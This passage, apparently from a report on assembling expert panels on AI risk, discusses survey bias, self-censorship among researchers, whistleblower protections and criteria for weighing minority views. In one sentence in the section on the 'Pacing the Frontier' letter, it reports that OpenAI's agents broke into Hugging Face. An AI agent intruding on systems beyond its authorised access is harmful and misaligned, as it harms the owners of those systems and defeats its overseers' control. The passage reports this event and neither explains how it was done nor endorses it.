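Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that for some, respondents had to assume machines would eventually outperform people at every task. He wanted careful analysis of each risk instead. His objection about assumptions applies to some of the questions, but the question that produced the headline 5% figure was only about "future AI advances".

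If many sceptics declined as he did, the survey would overstate concern. The possible size of the error is easy to work out. Let *o* be the share of respondents who are worried, and suppose that worried researchers are *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. The true share is then

*o* / (*o* + *k* × (1 − *o*)).

In a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case in which the roughly 40% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share of the field would then be 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. So even with a severe bias, nearly a fifth of the field would be worried, though the survey would make that group look about twice as large as it is.

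AI Impacts doubts that the bias is nearly that large. Its invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. These checks concern who answered the survey, so they don't address Dietterich's complaint about its questions.

The choice of venues left other gaps. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where critics such as Gebru publish. In the later round, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less.

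Someone who refuses a survey also hasn't necessarily been left out of an assessment. Dietterich is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, so he could raise his objections directly with its writers.

### A field that recruits people who agree with it

Assessors also choose authors by looking at who has published on a subject, and few people spend years studying a danger they think is imaginary. A search for experts on AI takeover will therefore find mostly people who are worried about it, even if the assessors reject no sceptics.

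In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. The community's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which kept them involved in public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn of monoculture, since the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and a small group has great influence on policy.

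The study explains how worried experts could become over-represented, but it does not show that any panel excluded anyone. Most fields recruit people who think their subject matters, and critics of the AI industry have their own institutes and conferences. The worried experts' shared origins also do not determine whether their arguments are sound. But a panel with five advisers from this community may get fewer than five independent opinions.

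Worried experts sometimes reply that sceptics haven't read the arguments, and the survey of 111 experts described earlier found that the least worried were the least familiar with them. But LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have debated the other side in public for years. A panel can reasonably use familiarity with the arguments to choose among sceptics, provided it also asks whether worried candidates have read the sceptics.

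### Steps for choosing a panel

Chance alone can leave a minority out. If a share *m* of a field holds a view and organisers pick *k* members at random, the probability that none of them holds it is (1 − *m*)ᵏ. A panel of ten will miss a view that 20% hold about 11% of the time, and a view that 5% hold about 60% of the time. Even a panel of forty will miss the 5% view about 13% of the time. Organisers who want to include a small minority therefore have to seek out people who hold its view.

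1. Divide the question before choosing people. How fast AI will improve, whether people can control it and how quickly institutions will adopt it call for different experts. LeCun's knowledge bears mostly on the design of AI systems and Narayanan and Kapoor's on adoption, so one "sceptic's seat" would not cover both.

2. List the main positions on each question, with the best available evidence of how many people hold them and in which group. Ask people in each camp who argues their case best. A worried researcher left to choose the sceptic may pick a weak one, and the reverse is just as likely.

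3. Separate those who judge from those who argue. The NIH's ulcer panel of 1994 heard advocates on both sides but chose members who had taken no public position. Few AI experts are so neutral, but a panel can still invite committed advocates as witnesses. This also avoids Mbeki's mistake of filling half the seats with a fringe.

4. Check the list for people who share employers, funders or a professional community, and replace some of them if one network dominates. Publish each member's interests. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. They also want rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

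5. Agree before drafting how the panel will choose its topics and what members can do if they disagree with the text. People are more likely to join if they know that their names won't appear under conclusions they reject.

6. Keep a record of who declined and why. If the leading sceptics refuse because they think the question is badly posed, the panel should ask them for a written statement of that objection and consider changing the question. It should also tell readers that they refused, so that nobody takes their absence for agreement.

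## Finding the views that researchers do not state in public

Panel members learn what their colleagues think mostly from papers, talks, interviews and posts, which record only what people were willing to say. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. They warn that the reasoning people express may not match their private reasoning. The totals also depend on whom the host invited, so they don't show how many researchers are worried.

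### Self-censorship, pluralistic ignorance and the spiral of silence

People censor themselves when they hold back an opinion because they fear the consequences of voicing it. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. The two often occur together, but either can exist alone. Employees who know that all their colleagues distrust the boss may still say nothing, and people can misjudge each other's opinions without anyone being afraid to speak.

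In 1993, in the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of their surveys with 468 students in all, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were, and this misperception was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation. Students could see how others behaved but not whether they shared the same unease.

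In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining support and stop voicing their own when it seems to be losing support. The view then looks rarer than it is, which leads more of its holders to go quiet. She called this the spiral of silence. Later reviews of the research found only a weak link between how popular people think their opinion is and how willing they are to voice it, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every unpopular view has a large silent following.

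Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 40 are worried about AI takeover. Five of the 40 say so regardless of what anyone thinks. The other 35 will speak only after hearing 10 others do so. They hear only five, so they stay silent, and observers count five worried researchers instead of 40. The silent 35 also conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them, a mistake known as pluralistic ignorance.

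A small change in how many researchers speak first can greatly change how many speak in total. If nine researchers spoke regardless of what others did, observers would count only those nine. If ten did, the other 30 would join them and observers would count 40. Everyone would also speak if thresholds were spread out, so that one person needed to hear five voices, the next needed six, and so on. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in 1978, when he argued that two crowds with nearly the same mix of people can behave quite differently.

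A sudden rise in the number of researchers voicing a view is also hard to interpret. If 5 researchers say publicly that they are worried one year and 40 do the next, perhaps 35 people changed their minds, or perhaps they were already worried and had not said so. The public warnings of September 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. The same problem would arise with 40 silent sceptics in a group where most people who speak are worried.

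### What correcting a false belief can do

If the 35 stay silent because they misjudge their colleagues, telling them the true number might be enough to make them speak. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested something similar in Saudi Arabia, in a study published in 2020. They gathered about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30, and privately asked each one whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes. Each man then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes, and roughly three quarters guessed too low.

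The economists told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. There was no clear difference in how many had found one.

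The experiment in Riyadh changed only what the men believed about each other, and some of them acted on it, though most still took the gift card. Nearly all the men accepted women working, so the true figure was very reassuring. A researcher who guessed that 10% of colleagues share a worry, and learns that 40% do, has less reason to feel safe than those men had. A survey may also show that a view is rarer than its holders thought, which could silence some who had been speaking.

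### What language researchers thought of each other

Correcting researchers' impressions of each other's views can help only if those impressions are wrong. The best data on this come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree with each, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%.

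The target group was people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were in this group, about 5% of its 6,323 members. The table gives their answers to some of the statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
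| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| AGI should be a significant concern for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The 2022 survey's largest gap between predicted and actual views was over scaling. Respondents expected the field to split almost evenly, but 83% of those who took a side rejected the idea. A panel that judged NLP researchers by the public excitement over large models would have been wrong about what most of them thought. Large models have improved greatly since then, so some of the 83% may have changed their minds.

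Some of the gap may come from how people guess. Someone with no idea what others think tends to pick a number near the middle, so guesses are too high for rare views and too low for common ones. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and most of the wrong guesses in the survey fit it. It also makes the accurate guesses about AGI less impressive, because the true shares were close to 50%.

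The survey is weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe. If anything, it is evidence against it, since respondents' average guess of the share who found a catastrophe plausible was within one percentage point of the actual share. But an average can be accurate because errors cancel out. If the 36% who agreed had guessed 20% and everyone else 47%, the average would still have been about 37%, and the worried minority would have thought their view much rarer than it was. To rule that out, an assessor would have to compare the two groups' guesses. It is not the most likely explanation, though, because psychologists usually find that people overestimate how many others share their opinions.

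The 36% is also an uncertain measure of worry about AI takeover. A faulty program that launched missiles would fit the statement, and "plausible" can mean anything from conceivable to likely. Some respondents disagreed only because they found the comparison to nuclear war too strong, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the figure understates serious concern about harm from AI.

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The survey asked for respondents' own views and their estimates of the community's views. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected colleagues to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. They correctly judged which lines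 of research the community thought promising.

Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of their 125 respondents through the web forum LessWrong, so the sample may not represent the field. Their result still suggests that alignment researchers who doubt that AGI is close underestimate how many of their colleagues agree. The forum version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also argues that highly engaged effective altruists were lukewarm about causes concerned with the far future, although they expected their community to be keener.

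*Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) reports that people its organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. The organisers put their questions to 15 researchers and plan to compare the answers with those of forum readers. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers in general the Metasurvey's two questions about catastrophe.

### Reasons to keep quiet on both sides

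Researchers who worry about catastrophe have had reason to expect ridicule, since the field's leaders called such warnings alarmist in 2009 and fearmongering in 2016. People now use "doomer" both as an insult and as a neutral label. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum commenter recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, including one of 65%, in a 2020 survey. The commenter feared making the community look weird, but gave the true figures anyway. The commenter felt this unease even though the survey went to a sympathetic audience of specialists and the commenter believed it was anonymous. This is one person's memory, so it is weak evidence of how common the feeling was.

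Sceptics face a similar problem inside safety groups. A junior researcher who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely may depend on colleagues and funders who regard it as the most important problem in the world, in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Berg and colleagues found misjudged AGI forecasts, which could arise because doubters speak up less or because people who expect AGI soon write more. Nobody appears to have measured how often doubters in safety groups keep quiet about their views.

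Doubts about AI's usefulness can also be awkward to voice. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, quotes the consultant Sonu Kapoor, who says managers want people on AI projects "who are unlikely to slow momentum with skepticism". LeadDev acknowledges that there is little data on whether such scepticism harms careers. An engineer who thinks AI is overrated at work may hold any view about catastrophic risk, so a panel shouldn't count these doubters on either side of that debate.

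### Contracts and whistleblower law

Some staff at AI companies have had contracts that penalised them for criticising their employer. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, refused, risking nearly $2 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The company has since removed the policy, according to The Information, a technology news site.

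A non-disparagement agreement can silence more people than those who sign it. In the worked example, ten researchers speak regardless of what others do, and the other 30 speak only after all ten have. If one of the ten had signed such an agreement, observers would have heard from 9 researchers instead of 40.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who criticize them over risks, and to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked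 at OpenAI.

California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that the law forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report critical risks and requires developers to offer an anonymous way to report them. Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

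Critics say California's AI law protects too few whistleblowers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The final text covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices such a risk has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

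Federal whistleblower protection for AI workers is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's failed attempt to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November. Three broader bills on advanced AI were also before Congress by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws.

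In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers to send her office confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The EU's AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

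The companies' own whistleblowing arrangements were hard to judge in 2025. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found that five of the six companies it examined did not publish their whistleblowing policies. The campaign graded only publication, so a company that published nothing could still have had a good policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed to a conflict of interest at OpenAI, where reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company against them.

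Even strong laws don't remove all fear of speaking out, because it is hard to prove why someone lost a job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues may decide that silence is safer. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for whistleblowers, so they had reason to choose a striking case.

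Whistleblower law covers people who report a specific danger or a violation. It gives little help to an employee who wants to share an opinion, such as that extinction is 20% likely or that the company exaggerates the risk of extinction to impress investors. A panel that wants such opinions has to offer its own promise of confidentiality.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter reveals

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools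 that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

The rise from 13 signatories in 2024 to more than 1,300 in 2026 does not by itself show that a threshold was crossed, because the signatories of the two letters made different requests and took different risks. In 2024 they criticised their employers. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive signed, and OpenAI put out a supportive statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". With leaders' support, signing was much less risky. In some teams, declining to sign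 may even have been the awkward choice.

The letter also gives little indication of how likely its signatories think a catastrophe is. Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1% could sign it as a precaution. The companies employ many more people than signed, and the others may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter. So the letter is good evidence that support for preparing a slowdown is common inside the companies, but it doesn't reliably show how many people hold each view on takeover.

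### Ways to elicit hidden views

Anonymous surveys are the easiest way to find opinions that people don't voice, because answering carries little risk even when speaking publicly would carry a lot. Their first weakness is that the people who answer may not represent the field. About 37% of the Metasurvey's respondents heard of it through Twitter, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the main NLP society. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the result. Its Harvard audience gave much higher estimates than AI researchers in general, although differences in wording, scale and date also contributed. Some people may also refuse to answer because they distrust the sponsor. For example, AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American, and a critic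 of that movement could ignore its survey for that reason.

Respondents may also doubt that a survey is really anonymous. In a small field, a job title, an employer and a date of first publication can identify one person. AIWI has run into this problem with its anonymous survey of staff at six leading companies, which asks what stops them from speaking up. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, but AIWI also has to keep out impostors, which it does partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says further down that its team monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may be harmless, but a nervous employee who reads both statements might decide not to take part.

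A method known as randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even from whoever runs the survey. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. Nobody can tell whether a given "yes" is sincere. If π is the true share who would say yes, the share who do say yes is

λ = ½ + ½π, so π = 2λ − 1.

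If 40% of researchers are worried, about 70% will say yes, and the assessor works back from 70% to 40%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 100 respondents, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 9 percentage points, compared with 5. The method also depends on people following the coin. If some refuse to say "yes" on heads, the worried group will look smaller than it is.

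Questions that ask respondents to guess what others think, like those in the Metasurvey, can reveal pluralistic ignorance, which a plain opinion survey cannot. The assessor compares the average guess with the actual share and checks whether holders of a view guess lower than everyone else. One weakness is that guesses tend to be pulled towards 50%. Another is that the actual share comes from whoever answered, so if the sample is unrepresentative, respondents who guess correctly about the field may seem wrong. Respondents' confidence doesn't help identify good guessers either. In the Metasurvey, those who were completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group, while those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5.

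Confidential interviews take much longer than surveys but show why people hold a view and what would change it. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk. Interviews can uncover an objection that nobody thought to put in a survey, such as LeCun's distinction between today's language models and the designs he expects to replace them. But the interviewer knows who is speaking, and people tend to soften their disagreement face to face. Readers can't check a summary of confidential remarks, and interviewers may best remember the remarks they agree with. A panel can reduce these problems by pairing a worried interviewer with a sceptical one and letting interviewees correct the summary of what they said.

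These methods have different weaknesses, so it helps when their results agree. If an anonymous survey finds that 30% of a group hold a view that almost nobody publishes, interviews with ten of them can show whether they fear the consequences of publishing it or never thought it worth a paper. An open question also brings out different concerns from a request for a probability, as the University College London survey showed, so the panel should decide which kind of question it needs before it starts.

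A panel can survey its own members first. Before the opening meeting, each member anonymously sends someone outside the panel an estimate of the chance of AI takeover by a fixed date and a guess at the panel's median estimate. The outsider then reports the results to all members. This takes a few minutes, and it has to happen before any discussion because members who have heard the chair's opinion may adjust their own. If the guesses are close to the true median, members have probably not misjudged each other much. If they are far off, the panel knows before it drafts anything that some members have assumed a consensus that doesn't exist.

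## Criteria for a credible minority position

A panel that has identified the minority positions in its field has to decide which to report. It usually can't do this by working out who is right, since the experts themselves disagree, so it needs signs of merit that members can check while the main question is still open. Philosophers have proposed several sets of such signs for other purposes. All of them fail in known ways, but a panel can still make a usable checklist out of them.

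### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Panel members are novices more often than their titles suggest, since a specialist in machine learning may know little about how fast companies adopt new technology. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
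2. how many other experts agree with each
3. what people who can judge expertise think of each, including the qualifications they have awarded
4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

A novice who can't follow the technical claims may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a fair sign of greater knowledge, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect practice in debating.

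Counting the experts on each side works only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to his own opinion. He proves the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that the first expert believes it, and Y the fact that the second does too. Learning both facts multiplies the odds on H by

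[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The second bracket measures how much evidence the second expert's agreement adds. Suppose she agrees with the first expert 80% of the time whether or not H is true. The bracket is then 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. If she checks the evidence herself, and would agree 80% of the time when H is true but only 40% when it is false, the bracket is 2 and her agreement doubles the odds of H. Agreement among a few people who checked for themselves can therefore be stronger evidence than agreement among many who didn't. Goldman says he would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

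Qualifications have a similar weakness, because the people who award them look for agreement with their own methods and basic beliefs. If a whole field shares a bias, its members will certify each other, and a novice will have trouble noticing the bias. Goldman mentions one such bias, which arises when a field excludes people with certain viewpoints and nobody gathers the evidence they would have looked for.

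Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often the experts on both sides have something to gain.

Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence, although a novice seldom knows them. He uses the example of an eclipse to explain how a novice can judge them. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. The method works only for claims that ordinary people can eventually check.

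### Longino's conditions for productive criticism

Unlike Goldman, who judges experts one at a time, the philosopher Helen Longino judges whole communities. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she argues that scientists can't see all of their own background assumptions, so they need critics who don't share them. Criticism can expose these assumptions only if the community meets four conditions. It must have public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members' beliefs must change over time in response. Critics and defenders must share some standards for judging claims. And members must treat each other as intellectual equals, so that nobody wins an argument by rank, although they can allow for differences in knowledge.

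These conditions apply to majorities as well as dissenters. The AI100 panel of 2016 did not meet the uptake condition when it rejected concern about AI takeover without answering Bostrom or Russell. Mbeki's panel gave the AIDS dissidents a venue, but its drafters refused to say whose claims had survived criticism.

People have also used Longino's account to identify bad dissenters, those who ignore criticism. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, reports the main objection, which is that somebody has to judge whether a dissenter has ignored a reply or has considered it and found it unconvincing. This is hardest to judge when a company is manufacturing doubt, because its scientists can always produce another question. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) concluded in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* that neither uptake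 nor shared standards succeeds as a test of whether dissenters deserve a hearing.

### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) try to identify when dissent holds science back. They start with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose work contradicted the IPCC's 2007 report. Most people would probably feel that something is wrong with this offer, but it is hard to say what. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and the wish for money or credit can help science by spreading researchers over more lines of work. Some climate sceptics are also sincere, and outsiders can rarely prove anyone's motives.

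Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at the research and its likely effects. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis H impedes science if all of these hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting H would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

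Their clearest example of the second and third conditions is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that acts like the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists have an explicit rule against choosing insensitive animals.

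Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent does damage because powerful groups spread it. After two critics published papers against the climate scientist Michael Mann's temperature graph, which Biddle and Leuschner consider deeply flawed papers, a US congressman demanded Mann's funding records, computer code and correspondence with reviewers. Mann had to get legal advice and lost research time. An equally bad paper against Einstein's account of simultaneity would not do this damage, because no industry would profit from spreading it.

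Dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, but dissent can also be harmful without meeting them. Miller reports that the conditions leave out some of the worst cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who reject childhood vaccines, work against the interests of drug companies, so the third condition doesn't apply to them. The second condition can also be hard to apply, because the two sides often disagree about who broke the rule. One group may discard as noise the data that another regards as a signal. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) also argues that severe consequences and outside agendas only make harmful dissent more likely, and that the core of the problem is skewed research combined with effective publicity.

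Relying on these conditions would also lead an assessor to examine sceptics of AI risk much more strictly than worried experts. A sceptic who plays down the dangers may well meet the first, third and fourth conditions simply by being wrong, since the companies would gain and the public would bear the harm. Someone who exaggerates the dangers would hardly ever meet the third.

Miller proposes replacement criteria, under which dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or if the dissenters set their evidential thresholds outside a workable range. He illustrates the last criterion with an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybirds. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared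 the corn safe.

Questions about justice are harder for a panel to answer. People who denied that HIV causes AIDS claimed that the drugs used to treat AIDS caused its symptoms, so each side could accuse the other of imposing an unfair risk on patients. Miller suggests asking whose view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but the panel started with that question.

### The case against silencing dissenters

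de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, conclude that the proposed criteria for picking out bad dissent are flawed, and that the usual strategies against it are ineffective and may make matters worse. A good test would have to identify bad dissent reliably and leave legitimate dissent alone, and they think that nobody has found one. In Intemann and de Melo-Martin, in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, they recommend working on the trust between scientists and the public instead of targeting dissenting views. One reply is that the public can't recognise manufactured doubt unless somebody points it out, which again requires a way to tell it from the honest kind.

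Their argument is convincing as a case against censorship, but a dissenter whom a panel leaves out can still publish, speak and apply for funds, so a mistaken omission usually does less harm than silencing. A panel also has to choose, because its report has limited space. A test too unreliable to justify silencing anyone may therefore be good enough to decide which positions to include. The difference in harm shrinks when governments treat the report as definitive, so the panel should publish its reasons for leaving a position out.

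### Dellsén on disagreement and trust

Some panels leave out dissent to protect their authority. In 1956 a committee of geneticists reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation and did not reveal how much its members disagreed about the uncertainties and the method of calculation, apparently because they feared losing the public's trust. Dellsén uses this case in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* to introduce an argument that such fears are mistaken.

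Experts who agree on a poorly supported theory probably reach agreement too easily, so they will tend to agree on other questions in their field as well. Experts who argue about most things but agree on one claim probably have good grounds for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a consensus is justified. Suppose also that open disagreement on neighbouring questions has a probability of 80% if the consensus is justified and 40% if it isn't. On learning that the experts do disagree about those questions, the reader should raise the 70% to

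(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 82%.

The numbers are invented, but the estimate rises whenever disagreement is more likely if the consensus is justified than if it is not. Dellsén limits the argument to factual questions within one field, so physicists' disagreements about the existence of God are no reason to trust their physics. Dellsén also accepts that other evidence can outweigh the argument.

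In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén (2021) considers dissent from the agreed claim itself. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, and Dellsén argues that a consensus with some holdouts is often stronger evidence for laypeople than unanimity. One reason is that unanimity might mean that nobody dares to object.

Neither argument justifies including a dissenter for appearances. Disagreement is informative only if the experts reached their views independently, so a sceptic whom the organisers invited to make the panel look open adds nothing. A company that pays for dissent can mislead readers in the same way.

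### A checklist for assessors

The proposals above suggest seven questions. An assessor should ask them about the position and its best defenders, because even a sound view can have foolish supporters.

1. **Relevant expertise.** Do some of the people who hold the view know the particular question, and not merely a neighbouring one? Goldman's third source belongs here, along with his warning about whole fields.
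2. **A stated mechanism.** Do they explain, step by step, how the thing they describe would happen? An assessor can then see which step the critics reject.
3. **Claims that evidence could count against.** What result would make them change their minds? In the corn study, the researcher had arranged the experiment so that the unwelcome result could not appear.
4. **Engagement with objections.** Have they answered the best objection in print, and has the view changed at all as a result? The assessor should ask this of the majority too.
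5. **Independent support.** How many people reached the view by their own route? Ten papers from one group of collaborators may amount to little more than one.
6. **Conflicts of interest.** Who gains on each side? For the reasons Biddle and Leuschner give, a conflict is a reason to examine the research closely, and by itself doesn't show that the research is wrong.
7. **The quality of the majority's rejection.** Have the people who reject the view examined it, or have they just repeated that it is fringe? Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, similarly argues that laypeople can and should evaluate how experts reached a consensus.

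### Whether the majority has heard the argument

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence on the last question. Field asked them how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it, so the share who had heard of it must be higher. Still, 63% of all respondents and 70% of the academics had either never heard of the term or only heard of it.

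In Field's survey, the respondents least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about AI risk. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, those sceptics have rejected a case they haven't heard, and their rejection should count for less.

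The reply is that worried people go looking for the arguments, so concern can also lead to familiarity. This is a real problem in this sample. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. A small group so different from the rest could produce much of the link between familiarity and concern by itself.

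The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion.

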